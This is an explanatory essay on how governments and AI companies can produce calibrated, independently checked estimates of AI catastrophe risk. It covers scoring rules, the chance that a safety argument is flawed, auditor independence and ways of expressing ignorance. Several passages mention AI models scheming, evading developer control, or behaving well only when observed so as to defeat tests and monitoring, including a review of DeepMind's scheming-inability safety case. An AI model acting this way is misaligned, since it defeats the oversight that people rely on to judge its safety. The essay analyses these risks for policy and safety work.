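# How governments and AI companies can produce credible, calibrated estimates of AI catastrophe

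## What an official estimate of AI catastrophe must do

An official estimate of AI catastrophe is a statement, from a government or a company that builds AI, of how likely an AI system is to cause death or damage on a very large scale. A minister may need one to decide whether to restrict a system, and a company's board to decide whether to release one. Neither can rely on past frequency, because AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new model, but does not require them to give a probability. It also prohibits all developers of such models from making materially false or misleading statements about that risk.

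Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptical forecaster initially put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while the median concerned forecaster put it at 25%. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates from public figures that went as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, offered 10% to 20% and added that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

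A minister who picks one of these figures is choosing which forecaster to trust. People usually decide this by looking at each forecaster's record.

### Calibration, and why one event cannot test it

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 separate events, about 20 should happen. If 60 do, that forecaster's "10%" means something closer to 30%. Weather forecasters can run this check all the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained only half the time when the forecast had been 80% or more.

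Brier's paper also introduced the scoring rule that now bears his name. In the modern form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. On that scale, the ten forecasts in his worked example scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella, so calibration is only a minimum requirement.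 Brier also wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to "hedge" or play the system. Under his score, they do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call any rule with that property "proper".

All of this needs many events. Suppose AI has caused no existential catastrophe by 2100. The 0.1% forecast then scores 0.000001, the 25% forecast scores 0.0625, and a forecast of exactly zero beats both. The ranking would be the same whether the true chance had been one in a million or one in four. If AI instead caused human extinction, nobody could score the forecasts.

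Distinguishing a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100 risk by counting outcomes takes hundreds of independent events, and nobody has that many trials of a technology's first catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 in 1,000 to each of a long series of independent events, and a critic thinks the true rate is 1 in 100. If the critic is right, the chance that n events pass without an occurrence is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. About 300 uneventful cases would therefore count heavily against the critic. But even if the forecaster is exactly right, the chance of a run that clean is only 74%, and one accident would make the result unclear. A test that wrongly rejects either side no more than 5% of the time needs about 630 events, with three or more occurrences counting in the critic's favor.

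That is the favourable case, in which someone has already separated out the rare events. Real track records mix them with elections and interest rates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that the two would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the Brier score. The number is so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and even on those events the expected difference in score is tiny.

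The figure of a trillion forecasts assumes that the two forecasters predict different sets of events, so chance differences in outcomes swamp the gap between their scores. If both forecast the same events, most of that chance variation cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, though that is still more than a human forecaster could make. Other scoring rules have this difficulty too. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of outcomes from a forecast with the wrong behaviour in its extreme tail.

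Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends these probabilities partly because they create accountability by letting outsiders see who keeps predicting AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones, but the two sides disagree about whether skill at forecasting milestones carries over to forecasting catastrophe. Most of the shorter-range questions that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its sceptical and concerned groups resolve by 2030, and the institute leaves open how much a good record on them should count for forecasts about 2100. A bad record seems easier to interpret, because repeatedly misjudging what AI will do in three years is a reason to give someone's longer-range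 forecasts less weight.

### Chance, ignorance and ceilings

The estimates also differ widely because of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates the difference with a die of which we have seen only three faces. The outcome of a roll is a matter of chance, but we could learn what the other three faces show by turning the die over. Lohn argues that epistemic uncertainty dominates questions about AI catastrophe.

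A percentage can easily hide the difference between chance and lack of knowledge, as one of Lohn's examples shows. In one analysis, AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The 95% describes chance inside the simulation. Nobody knows how far real leaders would defer to such advice in a world unlike the two-power contest that the study modelled, and running the simulation another thousand times would not help. A few months of testing may change what people know about a model, though no amount of study changes the odds of a coin toss. An estimate that separates the two kinds of uncertainty therefore also helps the minister judge whether it is worth waiting.

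Ignorance also makes it important to say whether a number is a risk estimate or a risk bound. A risk estimate is a best judgement of the probability, while a risk bound is a ceiling that the evidence puts on it, and the true value may be far lower or zero. The 300 uneventful cases above yield a bound. They make a rate above 1 in 100 hard to believe, but they would also have been uneventful if the event were physically impossible.

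People mistake upper bounds for best estimates, and best estimates for upper bounds. Suppose scientists show that some danger to all human life has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. A reader who takes this for a best estimate will multiply it by eight billion people and get eight million expected deaths, although the evidence is also compatible with zero expected deaths. A reader who takes a best estimate of 1 in 1,000 for an upper bound will wrongly conclude that the experts have ruled out a higher probability.

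Bounds on risk drawn from past experience are also weaker for AI than for, say, a type of aircraft. Each new model can do things its predecessors could not, so a hundred releases without a catastrophe don't count as a hundred tests of the next model.

### Which catastrophe

Some of the disagreement is about the event itself. SB 53 has the most exact definition. In the text that AGORA carries, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

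- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. It sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material.

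The forecasters who gave 0.1% and 25% were answering a question about existential catastrophe. People use the word "doom" more loosely in public debate. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The death of everyone is about eight orders of magnitude worse than the 51 casualties that meet California's threshold. A regulator might find a 1% chance of meeting that threshold over ten years reassuring, but a 1% chance of extinction over the same period would be an emergency. Anyone who estimates both probabilities must put the chance of meeting California's threshold at least as high as the chance of extinction by the same routes, because an incident that killed everyone would also meet the threshold.

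The wording of the question can change the answers a great deal. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same two groups about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, nearly closing the earlier 250-fold gap. Because the definition and the time span changed together, the figures do not separate their effects, but they show that an estimate without a stated event and period is close to meaningless.

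### Who checks the reasoning

If an estimate can't be tested against outcomes, someone has to examine the argument behind it, and the value of that review depends on how independent the reviewer is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside auditors of AI companies would need to be independent. Its proposals can be grouped into five areas: how reviewers are appointed, how they are paid, whether they have a stake in the result, what evidence they can see, and whether they have the right to publish.

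Appointment comes first because a company that chooses its own reviewer can look for a lenient one, which Brundage and colleagues report has caused recurring trouble in other industries. They want standard contract terms to make this harder. AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI, already requires that the reviewer's fee not depend on the findings. That is not enough, because a reviewer may still hope for the next contract or fear losing access. Auditing rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A specialist firm might struggle to stay below that because there are so few leading AI developers to audit.

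Financial conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because many of the people who understand AI systems best own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let others take part if they disclose their holdings.

Access covers the model's internals, the training process, governance records and interviews with staff, as well as the finished product. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and release of assessments that rely on confidential material, and sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was. The proposal would let companies correct factual errors and redact sensitive details, but the auditor would decide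 the conclusions.

The label "independent" is uninformative on its own, because a reviewer can do well in one respect and badly in another. An academic with no shares and no fee may see only what the public can see, while a contractor with deep access may need permission to publish anything. The more confidential material a reviewer sees, the more reason a company has to control what the reviewer publishes. Companies have begun to write rules on some of these points. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has sections on how to select external reviewers and on their timing and access. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that carry out external assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for them.

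### Being believed and deserving belief

An estimate deserves belief if people produced and checked it well, but audiences can reject a sound estimate or believe a poor one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves", yet people tend to treat a risk with a number attached as better founded than one described in words. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label.

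Governments seem to have a duty that private forecasters do not. A government that restricts what people may do must justify the restriction to those it burdens, and "a good forecaster said 5%" does not justify it. The duty applies equally to a government that decides to do nothing. Brundage and colleagues describe the aim as "well-calibrated trust", which rules out both unearned confidence and blanket suspicion.

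Different kinds of evidence help with different parts of an official estimate. Formal analysis can show how a possible error in the reasoning limits trust in any very small number, and how to express ignorance without reducing it to one figure, but it cannot supply the probability of catastrophe. The safety reviews of particle colliders show how scientists handled a feared event with no precedent, who checked their work and which mistakes got through. Because the colliders then ran without disaster, the reviewers' numbers remain untested. Reactors and the Space Shuttle provide a better test, because some of them failed and the official odds can be compared with the number of failures. Asteroids are the case where a real calculation is possible, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Surveys and forecasting tournaments measure what informed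 people think and how much they disagree, but their answers can be scored only on questions that resolve soon. The reports that companies and governments have published so far show which of the five kinds of independence their reviewers had. Experiments on readers measure who believes an uncertain estimate and why, but not whether they should believe it.

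## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Suppose a government report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a minister should not simply adopt that figure, because the report may contain a mistake. The figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound, but the minister needs a probability that also accounts for the chance that it isn't. Arguments that look solid have serious hidden flaws far more often than one time in a billion, so most of the risk may come from the possibility that this one is flawed.

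Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The laws of probability then give:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

P(X|A) is the figure in the report, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(¬A) is the argument-flaw probability, the chance that the argument contains an error serious enough to invalidate it. P(X|¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument contains such an error.

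In Ord and colleagues' example, the report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. They guess that the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these guesses gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes the total. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

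The same correction applies to a report's claim that a catastrophe is impossible. That claim sets P(X|A) to zero, which removes the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

The correction matters only when the published number is very small and the stakes are enormous. Adding 0.001 percentage points barely changes a 10% risk, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%. An additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is worth a minister's time, unlike the same chance of a house fire.

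### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies that seem to matter, and then does the sums. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, the chance that the whole argument is sound is:

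P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but useless for the orbits of electrons. If each of the three factors is 99%, the argument has about a 97% chance of being sound.

Some calculation errors are simple slips. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. Other errors appear only under extreme conditions, which is a concern for anyone calculating what will happen in an extreme event. For nine years, a search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that appeared only with very large lists.

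The best-known model failure is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and irradiated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one fisherman died.

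Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because of an error in theory. Kelvin used the planet's temperature and how it conducts heat to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A geologist who forgot radioactivity today would be making a modelling error, so whether an omission counts as a theory error or a modelling error depends on what is known at the time.

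The division is useful because a check on one part can leave the others unchecked. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that builds on the work of Ord and colleagues, quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that a physicist asked him to check a calculation of the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed right but that he could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since no experiment had reached the necessary energies. The physicist replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. An official could truthfully have said that an outside mathematician had verified the estimate, even though nobody had checked the part most likely to be wrong.

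### What the known error rates measure

Ord and colleagues look in several places for evidence of how large P(¬A) is in a real risk assessment, and some of that evidence is much more useful than the rest.

Ord and colleagues begin with retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was 6.3 per 100,000 papers. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The raw rate has since risen. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 60 per 100,000. But many retractions are not due to honest error. Ord and colleagues relied on a study that attributed 62% of retractions to unintentional mistakes, whereas a later count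 of 2,047 retracted papers, quoted in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, attributed only 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct.

The retraction rate understates how often papers are wrong, because many flawed papers are never retracted. But it may overstate how often a collider safety report is wrong, because such a report gets far more attention than an average biomedical paper.

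Hospital dosing errors show how often careful people make simple arithmetic mistakes when lives are at stake. Across several studies, the median error rate was about 5% of drug administrations, and between 15% and 40% of those errors were in the dose, so staff got the dose wrong roughly 1% to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and guess that one person working unchecked makes an error in about 1 in 1,000 simple calculations. If a colleague repeats the calculation and catches nine in ten errors, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000.

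Spreadsheets look much worse, since audits of those in real use have found errors in around 88% of them. But this is weak evidence about how often their conclusions are wrong, because a wrong cell may not affect the answer anyone uses. A similar caution applies to a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors.

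Mathematics is a better test of whether expert review removes serious errors. The algebraist George Bergman wrote 84 reviews of published papers for a reviewing journal. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, went through them all and judged that 28 reported a serious error. In 11 of those 28 cases, the claimed result was false. Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, points out that the papers all come from one area of algebra and that the choice of papers sent to Bergman may have skewed the sample. Bernstein finds the evidence for low error rates just as weak. In almost every area of mathematics, well under 1% of papers have had a published correction, but that may only mean that few people read them closely.

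The most relevant comparison would be with other safety analyses of dangerous systems. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the intensive and expensive analyses used to authorise such systems "are so often wrong". Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. We can't calculate a failure rate from famous failures, because people rarely write about the analyses that held up. Castle Bravo has the same limitation. It shows that first-rate physicists can get a high-stakes model badly wrong, but not how often they do. Official accident odds for reactors and the Space Shuttle come closer to a sample that someone could score against actual accidents.

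All this makes a P(¬A) of one in a billion hard to believe for any argument of moderate length, but it doesn't show whether P(¬A) for a well-reviewed assessment should be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

### The limit of a thousand expected deaths

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some critics feared might destroy the Earth. The world then had about 6.5 billion people. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the chance that it destroys the Earth must stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The flaw term alone, P(X|¬A) × P(¬A), must therefore stay below that limit too.

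Even if the safety argument is so good that only one in 10,000 arguments of similar apparent merit contains a serious error (P(¬A) = 10⁻⁴), P(X|¬A) must still be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought an estimate that low would be overconfident without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the last word.

They stressed that the numbers were illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on P(X|¬A), for which they had no evidence. A physicist who believes the disaster would have a one-in-a-million chance even if the safety report were worthless gets 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one expected death. That physicist and a critic who puts P(X|¬A) at 1% could agree on everything in the report but not on whether to switch the machine on.

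P(¬A) grows quickly with the length of the argument. One analysis of an American collider bounded the risk of a planet-destroying particle at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step has only a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say that this "would easily overshadow the risk estimate". That comparison skips a step, because 0.3% is the chance of an error, not of a disaster. The error term exceeds the published bound unless P(X|¬A) is below about one in 1.5 million, which is a strong assumption to make about a probability that nobody had estimated.

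### What a second argument adds

AI is a less mature subject than particle physics, so suppose that an AI company's safety argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being seriously flawed. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company has tested a new model and argues that it lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe, leaving a risk of 10⁻⁵. If the argument is flawed, the risk is 1%. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁵ × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻³

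The total is a hundred times the company's figure. More precise testing of the same kind would hardly help. If the company reduced P(X|A) from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ and left everything else alone, the total would fall by less than 1%.

A different argument for the same conclusion can help much more. Suppose the company also argues that its monitoring would stop a dangerous action even if the model were capable of one. Assume this argument also has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and that the risk is 10⁻⁵ if at least one argument is sound and 1% if both fail. The overall risk then depends on how often the two arguments fail together.

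| Arguments | Chance that all of them fail | P(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests only | 0.1 | about 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Tests and monitoring, independent | 0.01 | about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tests and monitoring, with monitoring failing half the time the tests fail | 0.05 | about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tests and monitoring, always failing together | 0.1 | about 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

An argument that fails independently of the tests cuts the risk by a factor of nine, but one that fails in half the cases where the tests fail only halves it. A model that recognised when it was being observed, and behaved well only then, could defeat both the tests and the monitoring.

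Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare it to running two versions of a program so that one can still work if the other fails. Safety arguments are usually drawn as trees of claims and evidence. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, note that a tree does not show how a single factor can undermine several branches.

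Shared flaws are common even where people try to avoid them. Of the eight false results in the first 51 reviews that Lamport examined, two were false because they relied on other papers that Bergman had already found to be wrong. Bernstein describes a worse case. In 2007 a refereed paper offered a proof that XCB, a disk encryption method, was secure, and XCB became a standard in 2010. Another refereed paper later exposed a flaw in the proof, broke XCB for disk blocks of unusual length, and gave a new proof for normal lengths. In October 2024 two teams broke XCB for normal lengths as well, and one of them found a fatal flaw in both proofs, so anyone who had counted the proofs as independent support would have been badly misled.

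Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to make an argument less likely to fail. Other people can repeat the calculations from scratch, and analysts can use other theories and models to predict the same risk. Where a model also predicts smaller and more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with the accident record. A "red team" can try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively, with each side criticising the other in turn. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often lower the probability of error by several orders of magnitude.

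### Objections and replies

The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote about the paper in a 2009 blog post, *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, and many of the objections to the paper appeared within a day or two. One reader complained that P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) are nearly impossible to determine. Another said that the formula chains unknowable probabilities together and produces uninformative answers.

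Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values can't be obtained. The collider example suggests that the formula can still be used by working backwards from the decision. Suppose a regulator in the invented AI case will accept a total risk of at most 10⁻⁴. If P(¬A) is 0.1, then P(X|¬A) has to be below about 1 in 1,100, and the regulator can then ask the company why anyone should believe it is that low. This doesn't make P(X|¬A) any less uncertain, but it shows which judgement the decision depends on.

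In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises a habit among people concerned with the far future of defending an implausible claim by saying that it surely deserves some non-trivial probability. He argues that anyone who proposes such a probability must support it with an extended and rigorous argument, and that 1% can be a very bold number. This criticism of estimates of P(X|¬A) applies most strongly where nobody has shown that the feared mechanism exists, as with planet-eating particles. It applies less strongly when the flawed argument was itself the reason for thinking that a known danger was absent. For example, if a company wrongly argues that its model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, the remaining danger involves familiar kinds of weapons and attackers.

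Experience can also narrow the estimate of P(X|¬A). Strigini (2023) observes that the longer a system runs safely, the less likely it is to be very dangerous, even if the original argument for its safety was worthless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument was flawed, and nobody knows how dangerous the system would then be. After 1,000 safe missions, the possibility of a flaw adds at most about 4 in 100,000 to the risk of the next one. A much more dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a much less dangerous one would add less risk. Like other bounds drawn from experience, this one is much weaker for AI because the models keep changing.

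Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make a disaster likely. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, and someone publishes a paper arguing that they will not be impaled by a pink unicorn, their chance of impalement is not 1 in 10,000. The formula already accounts for this, because there are so many other reasons to doubt the unicorn that P(X|¬A) is practically zero. Mathematics has milder examples. Of the 28 seriously flawed papers in Lamport's sample, 17 had no result that Bergman had reported as false, and *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many more cases in which a proof was wrong but the theorem was true. The objection is a good reason to estimate P(X|¬A) carefully, and it shows that P(¬A) should not be treated as the probability of disaster.

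Accounting for the chance that the argument is wrong could raise or lower a published risk of 30%. But when the published risk is one in a billion, almost any value of P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, is higher, so the correction nearly always raises the estimate.

Critics also rightly objected that retraction rates are a poor guide to how often heavily scrutinised reports are wrong. But the conclusion can hold even if P(¬A) is much lower. If P(¬A) in the original example is cut from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 and the other values stay the same, the total risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, still eleven times the published risk.

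One of Schneier's readers objected that the method would rule out dropping a pencil. The reader proposed the "pencilet" theory, in which a pencil dropped fast enough turns all matter into pencil. If physicists have a 10⁻⁴ chance of being wrong to reject the theory, and it has a 10% chance of being true if they are wrong, the reader put the expected deaths in "the millions", though the correct figure is about 60,000. Ord and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. With no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. The 10% is also indefensible, for the reason Thorstad gives. Colliders and AI systems are harder cases because declining to build them could also do harm, by delaying something that people turn out to need, and nobody can assume that the risks on each side cancel exactly.

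The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Predictions of near-certain doom

The formula treats extreme pessimism in the same way as extreme optimism. Suppose someone argues that AI will destroy humanity with a probability of 99.99%. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 20%, the probability of doom drops to about 92%. The chance of survival rises about 800-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 8%, and nearly all of that 8% comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Arguments for doom tend to have several steps, so the chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 10%.

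The formula barely changes moderate estimates. With the same 10% chance of a flaw and the same 20% risk if there is one, an estimate of 25% becomes 24.5%. The formula doesn't help anyone choose between moderate forecasts, and it isn't a reason to raise every estimate of AI risk.

An official who receives a very small estimate needs to find out whether it already allows for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. A safety report usually gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A forecaster who is asked for an overall probability should already have allowed for being wrong, and correcting that number again would count the same doubt twice.

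### Flaws in AI safety cases

Safety engineers have developed similar ideas. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from "the inevitability of uncertainty", the idea that people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. This idea has reached AI through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

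Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, separate the probability stated in a claim from the confidence that the argument supports the claim, much as Ord and colleagues separate P(X|A) from P(A). They examined a small fragment of an argument that an AI system could not help cyberattackers much. The fragment had seven components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. An argument with 70 such components would require about 99.93% in each. They doubt that anyone can reach such levels when the components are judgements about the future, though they note that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

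Even 95% confidence in a safety argument would leave a 5% chance, P(¬A), that the argument is wrong, which is large when the outcome could be a catastrophe. How much risk that 5% adds depends entirely on P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which a confidence score doesn't include.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers worked on it about a day a week for three months, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They praised its clarity but found serious problems, almost none of which were in the calculations.

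- **Theory.** The case assumed that an AI would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers answered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Nobody involved needed any stealth. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, is weaker, since it cost about $460 million and their own threshold for severe financial harm was $1 billion.
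- **Model.** The case did not specify whether "the AI model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
- **Evidence.** The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks. They gave only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. The reviewers also judged the stealth tests less independent of each other than their number suggested.

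The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in any decision to release the model. They did not estimate P(¬A), the probability that the safety argument is wrong, but a very small estimate would be hard to defend after reading their review.

Some safety cases now openly list their possible flaws. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a trial safety case for a coding agent lists "defeaters", meaning anything that could invalidate a claim, alongside its claims. Such a list can contain only the flaws that somebody has thought of. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did not expect lithium-7 to add to the yield, so it would not have been on their list.

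### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, which nearly eliminates calculation errors from that part of a safety argument. A proof can also establish things that would be impractical to show by testing. Showing by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, with 95% confidence, takes about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). If a proof covers most possible inputs and the rest come up only once in a million runs, the program can fail in up to 1 in 1,000 of those cases and still meet the target. Showing this takes about 3,000 tests of those cases without a failure.

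The theory and the model could still be wrong. Those 3,000 tests are informative only if they resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. Proofs that a program is correct also depend on assumptions about the software that translates it and the processor that runs it, as the software engineer Roderick Chapman acknowledged while defending such proofs in a discussion headed *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* (2019). Someone also has to specify what "correct" means before a computer can check for it. Bernstein notes that for some algorithms, such as a neural network that recognises faces, the only specifications that seem easy to write are lists of individual test cases. It is a good deal harder to specify what counts as not contributing to a catastrophe than what counts as a face.

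## Expressing ignorance without a single probability

Correcting a very small risk estimate for possible errors in the reasoning requires P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Usually nobody has evidence for that number, but once an official writes it down, it looks as well supported as one based on thousands of trials. In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn proposes that experts report how much they don't know as a separate quantity.

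### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's die has six faces, and we have seen three of them, one with a star and two blank. Only one face certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6. Two faces certainly have none, so a star is possible on the other 4/6. Someone who has to name a single probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces we have seen has a star.

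In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, the 1/6 is the Belief in a star and the 4/6 is its Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If we turned over the three hidden faces, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be the same number.

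For AI risk, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The Belief in catastrophe is C and its Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C / (C + N)

This formula leaves out ignorance, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. If one expert gives the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], both yield 25%. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the world has a one in four chance of catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence, and that evidence is three to one against catastrophe. Catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

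The formula is questionable. For an expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], it gives a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would be just as reasonable, and would raise the second expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%. But many different triplets would share a probability under that formula too, so Lohn's main point still holds.

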